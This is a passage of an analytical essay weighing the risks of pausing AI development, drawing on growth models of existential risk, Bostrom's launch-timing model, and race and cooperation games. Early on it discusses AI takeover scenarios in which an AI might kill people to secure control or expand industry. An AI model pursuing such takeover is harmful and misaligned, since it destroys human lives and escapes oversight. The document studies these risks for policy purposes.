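The largest part of Greenblatt's estimate of extinction risk, about 15 percentage points, comes from industrial growth. An AI that expanded its industry as fast as possible might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials. But Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay this growth by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Even a slight concern for people might therefore be enough to save them. Most of the remaining risk in his estimate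 comes from AI systems that kill people to make a takeover succeed, or that want to kill them.

A reader objected that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy, so an AI that slightly preferred a living Earth to a dead one might still prefer an extra galaxy. Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he meant being willing to give up that tiny share of resources. He argued that people have this kind of concern, since even most utilitarians would not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. They disagree about whether an AI's concern for people would work the same way.

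*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives a selfish reason for an AI to spare people. In its model, an extremely powerful AI behaves like a secure autocrat, who avoids ruining his subjects because he lives off what they produce. An AI that cared only about the short term would have less reason for restraint. The argument assumes that people still produce something the AI wants, which may not be true once machines can do all human work.

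But survival is not always better than death. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years, and a world ruler with advanced AI could do far more harm. *Extreme power concentration* notes that a completely secure ruler would have no practical need to torture dissidents or censor speech, but might still do so out of spite or fanaticism. *Alignment to evil* reports that a tenth of people say they would want to create a hell with eternal suffering. That is weak evidence about how they would behave in power, but even a small cruel minority matters if cruel people are more likely to seize control.

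Some of Davidson's readers therefore thought that extinction could be preferable to certain human rulers. An AI could also cause extreme suffering, for instance by harming people to threaten another powerful being that cared about them. Greenblatt thinks this is possible but unlikely.

### Counting present people or future generations

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. According to The New York Review of Books, he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because killing the last 1% would end humanity's future. Someone who counts only people alive now would find the last 1% of deaths no worse than any other 1%.

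For that person, the comparison depends on how many people die and how the rest live. Suppose an AI takeover kills half of all people, as Greenblatt estimates, and each survivor loses 40% of the value of their remaining life. The average loss is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$ of a life. If a tyranny killed 5% and took 40% from the rest, the loss would be 0.43, giving a weight of $0.43/0.7$, or about 0.6. If life under the tyranny were worse than death, and each survivor lost 150%, the weight would be about 2.1. Whether the regime lasted one century or a hundred would make little difference, unless medicine kept people now living alive that long.

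Some people hold that creating happy people is neutral but creating miserable people is bad. On this view, extinction is bad only because of the deaths it involves, while a cruel regime does more harm with each new generation, so they could give a long and brutal tyranny a weight far above 1. Ord discusses such views in *Appendix B* of his book and finds that many have implausible consequences.

A person who values all future generations needs to ask how much of a good future each outcome would preserve. If a good future is worth 1, a tyranny preserves $t$ of it and an AI takeover preserves $a$, then

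$$w = \frac{1-t}{1-a}.$$

If both outcomes leave nothing of value, the weight is 1. If an AI takeover leaves nothing of value, but people have a 30% chance of recovering fully from the tyranny, the weight is 0.7. If instead the AI creates 30% of the value of a good future and the tyrant only 5%, the weight is about 1.4.

Davidson expects that an AI that took over might waste much of the future but would still create a lot that people would recognise as valuable. His critics think its goals would probably have nothing to do with human values, which would make $a$ close to zero. They also disagree about $t$. One reader thought most of the universe might do well under a human dictator, since few tyrants care what happens in distant galaxies. Another replied that a power-seeking ruler would take those galaxies anyway, to store energy and live as long as possible.

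### Whether a halt avoids the choice

The halt that Scher and colleagues favour would prevent both outcomes, since there would be no superintelligence to take over or serve a dictator. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI, likewise concludes that only a path leading to a halt keeps the danger acceptably low.

Without a halt, people may have to choose which danger to reduce. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques make AI takeover less likely but catastrophic misuse by people more likely. If human tyranny were much worse than AI takeover, some alignment research could do more harm than good. A halt would give researchers time to look for methods that reduce both risks.

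But a halt prevents only tyranny that depends on superintelligence. A regime that seized the treaty's inspectors and chip controls could impose tyranny without it. MIRI acknowledges that any safe path involves giving fewer parties control over AI. It considers the resulting risk of authoritarian lock-in relatively low if many countries build the system together, and more severe if one country has already gained a decisive advantage. Estimating the treaty's value therefore still requires deciding how much weight to give tyranny.

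### Which weights remain plausible

For someone who values future generations, the weight on lasting tyranny relative to AI takeover lies between 0.5 and 2, as long as each outcome preserves between none and half of the value of a good future. Most arguments about character, recovery and survival move the weight within that range. A weight well below 0.5 is reasonable if the tyranny would probably be a dark age. A weight well above 2 requires either that a future under tyranny be worse than no future at all or that an AI takeover turn out fairly well.

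The table gives the highest risk of tyranny that a safeguard could carry and still be worth having, if all the baseline risk comes from AI takeover and a 2% risk of takeover remains while the safeguard holds.

| Severity weight | Limit with a 30% baseline | Limit with a 10% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 16% |
| 1 | 29% | 8% |
| 2 | 14% | 4% |
| 10 | 3% | 0.8% |

A small chance of extreme cruelty under a tyranny can greatly raise the average weight. Someone who thinks a tyranny would most likely be a little better than an AI takeover (a weight of 0.8), but sees a 5% chance that it would be 20 times as bad as a takeover, should use an average of about 1.8. An equally small chance that an AI would cause suffering on that scale would bring the weight back down. The arguments leave a range of roughly 0.5 to 2 for people who set both extremes aside, and no firm upper limit for those who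 give high priority to suffering.

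## Economic models of whether stalled progress is safe

If AI progress stalled, humanity would remain exposed to other dangers, perhaps for a very long time. Economists have modelled how this risk builds up and disagree about whether stopping progress is safe.

William MacAskill made the argument informally in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he compares humanity to someone climbing a cliff without ropes. A climber who rests halfway up will eventually tire and fall. Similarly, a society that stops at a dangerous level of technology faces the same risk every year, and even a small annual risk adds up.

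### How risk adds up when progress stops

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, put this argument into mathematical form. They start from the hazard rate $h$, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. In each short period, the chance of having survived shrinks in proportion to $h$, so the chance of surviving until time $T$ is

$$S(T) = e^{-\int_0^T h(t)\,dt}.$$

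The integral is the area under a graph of the hazard rate over time. If the hazard rate stays at 0.2% a year, the area after a century is 0.2, and the chance of a catastrophe is $1 - e^{-0.2}$, or about 18%. After a thousand years, the chance is about 86%.

If technology stops for good at a level where the hazard rate is above zero, the area under the hazard curve keeps growing and the chance of survival falls towards zero. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard rate falls towards zero quickly enough to keep the total area finite. Suppose the rate starts at 0.2% a year and halves every 50 years. The total area is about 0.14, and the chance of a catastrophe over all future time is about 13%. That is less than the risk from a single century at a constant 0.2% a year.

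Faster progress can reduce the total by shortening the time spent at each dangerous level. If the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology $A$, the total area is

$$X = \int h(A)\,\frac{dt}{dA}\,dA,$$

which adds up the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there. A stage with a hazard of 0.5% a year carries a risk of 18% if it lasts 40 years, but only 9.5% if humanity gets through it in 20. Speeding up may look reckless at the time, because it brings dangerous inventions forward, but it lowers the total risk if a safe level lies ahead. If no safe level lies ahead, the area is infinite at any speed, and catastrophe is certain in the end.

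Going back to an earlier level of technology would not help for long. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If the world were sent back often enough, one of the standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

### Why richer societies might buy more safety

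Technology seems to have made the world more dangerous so far, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that it could eventually make the world safer, because safety is a luxury. Existential risk might follow what economists call a "Kuznets curve", like pollution, which rises as a poor country develops and falls once people are rich enough to pay for a cleaner environment.

In their model, $A$ is the most that people could consume with the technology they have, and a planner chooses the fraction $x$ that they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning risky technologies. The hazard rate is

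$$h = \bar{h}\,A^{\alpha}x^{\beta},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is a constant. A further number, $\gamma$, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely under these conditions:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\alpha > 0$ | If policy does not change, better technology makes the world more dangerous |
| $\beta > \alpha$ | If people kept their consumption fixed and put all further growth into safety, the hazard rate would fall |
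| $\beta > 1$ | Each further sacrifice for safety achieves less than the one before |
| $\gamma > 1$ | Extra consumption loses value so quickly that even unlimited wealth brings limited benefit |

At first people are poor and consume everything, so the hazard rate rises with technology. Later, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they give up a growing share of it for safety. If technology grows at rate $g$, the hazard rate eventually falls at a rate of

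$$\frac{(\beta-\alpha)(\gamma-1)}{\beta+\gamma-1}\,g.$$

If $\gamma$ is 1 or less, the hazard rate does not fall fast enough, and a catastrophe is certain in the end.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with 2% growth, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1.5$ and a present hazard of about 0.1% a year. In this example, the hazard rate starts to fall about 25 years from now, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden leap of ten years' progress would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

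On the same figures, stopping all technology for ten years at today's hazard rate and then continuing as before would lower the chance of survival by about 0.6 percentage points. A century's halt would lower it by about 6 points. A modest reduction in AI risk would therefore justify a pause of a decade or two, even in a model where permanent stagnation is fatal.

A permanent slowdown could be as bad as a complete halt. If technology grew in proportion to a power of time, $t^k$, survival in this example would require $k$ above 5.

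### Whether the dangerous period will end

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a short period of high risk that will give way to lasting safety. According to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for this view but rejects that argument. He was responding to a 2020 draft by Aschenbrenner in which risk came from consumption. Thorstad argues that the most worrying risks come from new technology, and that a willingness to consume less will not necessarily reduce them.

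Part of this criticism does not apply to the 2024 model, because its hazard rate rises directly with technology. But the model still assumes that safety measures can more than offset the added risk ($\beta > \alpha$), and Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not show that this is true of engineered pathogens or AI. In the 2020 draft, Aschenbrenner conceded that an eventual catastrophe might be impossible to avert if risk grows quickly enough with the size of the economy and research becomes less productive.

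If Thorstad is right, stagnation is still not safe, but humanity loses less by it, because progress would not have led to safety either. The choice then affects only how long humanity lasts. If stagnation kept the hazard rate at 0.02% a year and further progress raised it permanently to 0.2%, humanity could expect to survive for 5,000 years by stopping and 500 by continuing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth can shorten humanity's life expectancy in this way, and in slides for a January 2025 conference they add that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow down.

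Stopping progress might be attractive even if a safe future lies ahead. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an online discussion, pointed out that risk might be low now and rise very high before it falls. Suppose the current risk of catastrophe is 0.01% a year, and reaching safety requires living through 30 years at 2% a year. The total risk over those 30 years is 45%, and it would take 6,000 years of stagnation to accumulate the same risk. People could use some of that time to look for a less dangerous way to reach safety.

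### When speeding up makes things worse

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster progress removes all hope of survival. Suppose that the world gets safer over time for reasons that have nothing to do with technology, so that the hazard rate is

$$h = (1+t)^{k}\,(1+t)^{-2}.$$

The first factor is technology, which grows faster when $k$ is larger, and the second is the effect of safety measures. If $k$ is less than 1, the total area is $1/(1-k)$ and humanity may survive. If faster progress pushes $k$ to 1 or more, the area becomes infinite and survival is impossible.

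In this example, stopping growth is safest. With no growth ($k = 0$), the area is 1 and the chance of survival is about 37%, compared with about 14% when $k$ is one half. This is because safety measures keep improving without new technology. Governments could likewise keep dismantling nuclear weapons or repairing relations with rivals while technology stood still. The stagnation result assumes that they would not, or that such efforts would eventually stop helping.

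The result also depends on where the danger comes from. The hazard discussed so far is a state risk, which builds up while the world remains in a given condition. A transition risk comes from the step to a new technology, as when a laboratory runs an untried experiment, and stopping progress avoids it.

Suppose ten such experiments lie ahead, each with a 2% chance of destroying humanity. Running them all carries an 18% risk, whether they take ten years or a hundred. Stopping after three limits the risk to 6%. Speed matters only if running experiments close together changes how dangerous they are. It may well make them more dangerous, since scientists have less time to learn from one before starting the next. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a good policy response could still make faster progress safer in some of these cases, because one safety measure can sometimes cover several experiments.

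Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since changed their emphasis. The 2024 version of their paper concluded that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually want faster progress. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) instead describes a risk-minimising growth rate that is "typically positive and may easily be high", so progress can be too fast as well as too slow. According to passages quoted in a business article, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest rate can be finite if experiments are more dangerous when they happen together, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk. The revision keeps the case against permanent stagnation but weakens the general case for faster progress.

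### Models in which AI is the danger

The economist Charles Jones reaches a more cautious conclusion in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. Society can stop at any time and is then safe forever.

Jones finds that society should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With these numbers the limit is 10. He estimates that the current value in the United States is about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average yearly consumption is around $40,000.

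When $\gamma = 1$, the value of life rises slowly with wealth, so society should use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. When $\gamma = 2$, it should stop after four and a half years, accepting a 4% chance of extinction. If the AI carries a 2% yearly risk, the limit falls to 5, so society should not use it at all. Jones stresses that he made up these risks to show how sensitive the answer is.

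The one important exception he finds is that people should accept much more risk if AI would help them live longer. This benefit is a reason against a plateau, but it does not make human extinction less likely.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner consider AI that raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year but may kill everyone at once. At a 3% discount rate on future welfare, a planner should accept at most a 0.28% chance of extinction if $\gamma = 1.5$, but up to about 45% if $\gamma = 1$.

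Trammell and Aschenbrenner's optimism depends on the same condition, $\gamma > 1$, that leads to caution in these models. When extra wealth adds little to their lives, people are willing to spend a lot on safety, but they also have little reason to gamble on AI to get richer. The main difference between the models is that Jones assumes stopping progress is safe, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume it is not.

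### How dangerous the world is without better AI

Growiec and Prettner also consider dangers from sources other than AI. A constant background risk doesn't affect their conclusions unless AI would change that risk. AI might reduce it by designing vaccines or helping enforce nuclear disarmament, or increase it by helping people make pathogens. But they think the danger from AI is several orders of magnitude greater than any background risk AI could remove.

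They estimate that natural dangers alone would leave humanity at least a few hundred thousand years. Adding nuclear and biological weapons shortens this by perhaps one or two orders of magnitude, so 300,000 years would become 3,000 to 30,000. Other estimates of the risk are higher. Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century at about one in six, with about 10 percentage points from AI. Forecasters on Metaculus, an online prediction site, gave a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about 3 points from AI.

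| Source of the estimate | Dangers included | Hazard per year | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example | All human-made dangers | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Ord | Everything except AI | About 0.07% | About 7% |
| Metaculus | Everything except AI | About 0.03% | About 3% |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Nature, nuclear and biological weapons | 0.003% to 0.03% | 0.3% to 3% |

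These are all judgements, and they do not all define catastrophe the same way, but they differ enough to change how valuable a plateau would be.

Suppose that dangers other than AI carry a hazard of 0.2% a year without better AI and 0.1% with it. Suppose also that a plateau in AI progress lasts a century and leaves a 2% risk from existing AI over that time. The chance of surviving the century is then $0.98 \times e^{-0.2}$, or about 80%. Without the plateau it is $(1-a)\,e^{-0.1}$, where $a$ is the risk from AI over the century. The plateau is safer if $a$ is above about 11%.

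If the other hazards carry a risk of only 0.03% a year, a century-long plateau is safer whenever the AI risk is above about 3.5%. If they carry a risk of 0.2% a year and the plateau lasts a thousand years, the AI risk must be above about 64% for the plateau to be safer. People who put AI risk at 10% and people who put it at 50% could therefore agree that a short plateau is worthwhile but disagree about a long one.

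### A plateau in AI is not a halt in all technology

The stagnation result concerns technology as a whole, and most technology could still advance if AI plateaued. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing all research. They also say their argument is not a case against regulating dangerous technologies.

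Some readers have applied it to AI anyway. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please! about the 2024 version, argues that if safe AI takes ten steps, taking them in five years means less exposure to danger than taking them in 20. This is true if the danger comes from the AI systems already in use between steps. But if any step might produce a system that nobody can control, going faster does not avoid that danger and leaves less time to prepare for it.

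*The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the Australian economist and politician Andrew Leigh published by the Australian Treasury, offers a more useful way to apply growth models to a single technology. Leigh treats extinction risk as a contest between dangerous capability and defensive capacity. A plateau in AI would hold back some of both, so it would make the world safer if AI adds more to dangerous capability than to defence. Leigh argues that markets tend to favour dangerous capability, because companies profit from capability while much of the benefit of defence goes to other people.

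Over time, a plateau in AI could turn into the broader stagnation that Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn about. New ideas are becoming harder to find, and MacAskill points out that shrinking populations will eventually supply fewer researchers to look for them. Advanced AI could make up for this shortage. Growiec and Prettner assume that growth would continue without advanced AI, but they acknowledge that ageing populations and diminishing returns to research make this uncertain. The risk of stagnation is a much stronger reason to worry about a plateau lasting centuries than one lasting 20 years.

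A plateau would also leave existing AI in place. Hackers, terrorists and governments that spy on their citizens could keep using today's systems, and would probably find new uses for them as they became cheaper to run. In the models' terms, these abilities would add to the hazard rate every year, and they would be more dangerous the later the plateau began. But defenders would face a fixed set of abilities instead of a growing one, and might eventually catch up.

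AI progress shows no sign of a plateau yet. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. In November it reported a new record of 174, five points above the previous high and ahead of the earlier trend. Progress could still run into a technical limit, but these figures give no reason to expect one soon. A plateau near the present level would therefore probably require a deliberate halt, which raises enforcement problems that a technical plateau does not.

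## Models of when a pause or a race adds to the danger

Most people who want to pause AI development want the pause to end once AI is safer. Timing models estimate how long a single decision-maker should wait before launching a dangerous but valuable system. Race models describe what happens when several developers each choose their own pace.

### How long to wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He counts only the interests of people alive now and looks for the launch date that gives them the longest lives on average.

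Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. After a successful launch, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let $x$ be the chance that launching kills everyone at once. Launching now is better than never launching if

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400} \approx 0.97.$$

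This limit of 97% depends on the enormous gain in lifespan. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

People could also launch later, after safety research has lowered the risk. Let $p$ be the risk of launching today, $r$ the rate at which research reduces it, $m_0 = 1/40$ the yearly death rate now and $m_1 = 1/1400$ the rate after a successful launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

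$$r\,p > m_0(1-p) - m_1.$$

Waiting a year is worthwhile when the fall in launch risk is greater than the loss from delay. That loss is the chance that a person dies during the year and misses a launch that would have succeeded, minus a small credit for the year that people live while they wait. If research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 19%, which takes about nine years from a starting risk of 50%.

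The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the best delay for many combinations, including these:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
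| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the starting risk is high and research progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done. People who care less about the distant future should wait longer, because they value the extra centuries less. A 3% yearly discount rate raises the best delay from zero to 29 years when the starting risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year.

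Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after a dangerous system exists, because researchers can then study it. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for the following five. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment.

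### What the timing model leaves out

The answer changes greatly if future generations count. For someone who wants humanity to survive, the cost of waiting is the chance that another disaster destroys humanity first, which is much smaller than each person's chance of dying. Suppose that this hazard is 0.1% a year, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, and that a successful launch would end it. If $h$ is the hazard, waiting lowers the total risk until the launch risk falls to

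$$\frac{h}{h+r} \approx 0.9\%.$$

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, this takes about 38 years instead of nine. The total chance of extinction, including from other disasters during the wait, is then about 5%, compared with 19% on Bostrom's schedule.

Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations to later work. Critics object that people alive today also care what happens to humanity after they die, so counting only their own years of life leaves out part of what they want. His model is useful for estimating what people alive today would lose from a delay, but not for determining whether a pause lowers existential risk.

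The model also assumes that someone can choose the launch date. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody has this control and that trying to delay AI could make matters worse. He therefore draws no policy conclusion from the timing results alone.

### Which harms are true countervailing risks

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Most involve wasted effort, AI work moving elsewhere, an enforcement apparatus, or a sudden jump or permanent ban after the pause.

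Critics reply that many of these items describe a failed pause. If companies continue the work in secret, for example, they have not paused, and this is no reason to think that going faster would be safer. The critics add that governments control nuclear materials without a global tyranny, and that a real pause would also stop chips and algorithms from improving.

They are right that failure alone is not a countervailing risk, since it only lowers $d$, the chance that the safeguard holds. But some failed attempts leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried. By that test, the items come out as follows:

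| Group | Harm on Bostrom's list | Is it a countervailing risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted effort | The pause comes too early, and people refuse a later one | Yes, if the later pause would have worked |
| | Bad rules add paperwork and crowd out real safety work | Only to the extent that they crowd out safety work |
| | Governments ignore the warnings, nothing happens, and people stop listening | Yes, but it comes from the campaign and not from a pause |
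| | Campaigners turn to extremism, and attitudes to AI become polarised | Yes, but again from the campaign |
| | AI companies close ranks and sideline safety researchers | Yes, but critics say companies are doing this already |
| Displacement | Work moves underground or to less careful developers | Yes, if they are more dangerous than the developers who stop |
| | An exemption for national security moves work to the armed forces | Yes, because it favours destructive uses and makes coups easier |
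| | The campaign alerts governments to AI's strategic value | Probably small, since governments already compete over AI |
| | Countries cheat on a treaty or accuse each other of cheating | Cheating is mainly a failure, but a conflict over it is a new danger |
| Enforcement | A strong control apparatus leads towards totalitarianism | Yes, even if the pause works |
| Afterwards | Computing power and algorithms build up and allow a sudden jump | Yes, if the jump is more dangerous than steady progress |
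| | A short pause becomes a permanent ban | Yes, if humanity needs advanced AI to flourish or survive |
| Other | A recession makes people more hostile to one another | Weak, since economies can grow without more advanced AI |
| | Existing AI and other dangers threaten people for longer | Yes, if better AI would have reduced those dangers |

Of these harms, only the enforcement apparatus, the permanent ban and the longer exposure to other dangers would follow from a pause that works as intended. These three belong in the new risk $q$, while most of the others raise the risk after a failed attempt.

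### Sudden jumps and permanent bans

Bostrom uses the term "overhang" for the computing power and algorithms that build up during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) provides a way to estimate the size of an overhang. In Gan's model, two countries can pause when AI begins to automate machine-learning engineering. At full speed, the leading country would need another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

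In Gan's model, computing power keeps doubling every six months while AI development is paused, so after two years there is 16 times as much. Gan assumes that this makes research four times as fast. The step that would have taken 18 months then takes about six and a half months, which leaves much less time to notice and correct problems.

But the countries in the model also do safety research during the pause, and the benefit of that research is much greater than the harm from the overhang. Even a year of research at the ordinary rate removes almost two-thirds of the risk at every later stage. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. A joint pause lowers it to 27% if it lasts 12 months and to 7% if it lasts 24.

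Those figures are based on the assumption that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them completes the last step, perhaps because its AI can protect everyone. If each country's programme remains dangerous until it is complete, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79%. The starting risks come from the AI Futures Project's scenario and are not measurements. Overhang is therefore a serious objection to a pause in which chip production continues but safety research makes little progress. It is a much weaker objection to a pause that also limits chips, though such a pause needs stricter enforcement.

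Making the pause permanent would avoid the jump but risk the stagnation described in growth models. Bostrom suggests that a ban could become permanent without anyone intending it, because whenever the agreed end date arrives, the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer, especially if they are neither old nor ill. Competition would normally prevent this, but an international body with wide discretion could keep postponing the date.

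### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models teams that trade safety for speed. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ builds AI first. Its AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ measures enmity. If $e$ is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

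Consider two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let $\Delta$ be the leader's advantage. If the leader chooses safety $s$, its rival can win by cutting its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$. Winning this way is worth about $s-\Delta$ to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth $s(1-e)$. The rival has no reason to overtake if

$$s-\Delta \le s(1-e), \qquad\text{so}\qquad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

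The leader therefore chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, up to a maximum of 1. With an advantage of $\Delta = 0.3$ and full enmity ($e = 1$), the safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6 and lowers the chance of disaster to 40%.

The number of teams and what they know also matter. If $\mu$ is 2, so that skill can make twice as much difference as cutting safety, the model gives these chances of disaster:

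| What teams know about capabilities | Two teams, $e=1$ | Two teams, $e=0.5$ | Five teams, $e=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about their own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about any team's capability gains only a small chance of winning from each cut in safety, but a team that knows its rival is close can see that a small cut may decide the race. Adding teams usually makes a close race more likely. But it can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took large risks. When skill matters little and enmity between teams is low, it can also be safer for teams to know each other's capability than for each to know only its own.

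### When restricting the leader helps

Under the formula $\Delta/e$, a restriction on the leader can raise or lower the danger. In the two-team example with full enmity, suppose a new rule cuts the leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.2. If enmity does not change, the chance of disaster rises from 70% to 80%. If the rule also halves enmity, perhaps because the rival accepts the same limits and begins to trust the leader, the chance falls to 60%. The restriction lowers the danger only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the leader's advantage.

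Gan finds that the design of the restriction also matters. The follower in Gan's model is six months behind and gets about 81% of its initial progress by copying the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy and needs 12 months to catch up. A leader that spends those 12 months on safety research lowers the global risk from 80% to 29%, almost as much as a joint pause of the same length.

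Two other limits on the leader increase the global risk. A cap on the monthly risk from its own programme raises it to 97%, and a rule that its researchers must use older AI models raises it to 87%. Both rules lower the risk from the leader itself, but they slow it most in the late stages, when AI is most dangerous, and let an unrestricted rival catch up. If the delay is instead spread over the whole period, with the leader always devoting 5% of its computing power to improving AI and 25% to safety, the global risk falls to 41%.

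Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leader in AI development to use up its own lead on safety research, because this needs no enforcement apparatus and ends when a rival catches up. However, the lead may be too short. In one scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the leader needs 35.5 months of safety research to keep the risk below a chosen ceiling, but it can pause for only 12 months before a rival overtakes it. Bostrom thinks any actual lead today is only a few months.

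In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. If countries behave the same way, a restriction that causes a careful leader to fall behind could make it less careful.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) studies language models using a version of the game in which safe development moves a company forward by 1 each round and unsafe development by 1.5. Unsafe choices also raise the risk of a setback, but only the company in front can suffer one. The game therefore does not closely resemble a race towards a shared catastrophe, in which a company that is behind would have more reason to be careful because a disaster could kill everyone.

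### Whether rivals can restrain each other

Supporters of racing often describe AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing makes a rival more likely to race. A country that takes this effect into account may find that restraint is in its own interest.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether restraint can last. Fudenberg and Koh wrote it after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down and other company leaders supported the idea. In their model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle.

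Let $g$ be the speed of safety research as a share of the fastest possible development speed. Progress raises a firm's own profits at rate $\alpha$ and lowers its rival's at rate $\beta$. If the hazard rate jumps to a constant $\lambda$ whenever AI gets ahead of safety, the outcome depends on two thresholds:

$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta) \quad\text{and}\quad (1-g)\alpha.$$

With $g = 0.5$, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the hazard thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is below 0.5, neither firm will keep to a safe pace. Between 0.5 and 1, they may both race or both hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 1, constant racing is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival does not. If safety research speeds up to $g = 0.9$, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so restraint becomes possible at much lower hazard levels. An agreement is most useful between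 the two thresholds, where it can change what each firm expects of the other.

In contrast to the earlier finding about information, Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide progress until they deploy a system, because a firm can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose their safety level only once, so they can use information to win but not to punish a rival for breaking an agreement. Transparency is therefore more likely to help when rivals have agreed to hold back and can still respond to cheating. It may do harm in a final sprint, when rivals learn only how close the race is.

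Greater danger may not slow a race between states. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that falls behind loses profits but survives. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers governments that see coming second as an unlimited loss, and finds that they may rationally remove safety measures to go faster, however bad a disaster would be. Reducing the loser's losses, for instance by sharing technology or merging projects, could then do more to slow the race than warning about catastrophe.

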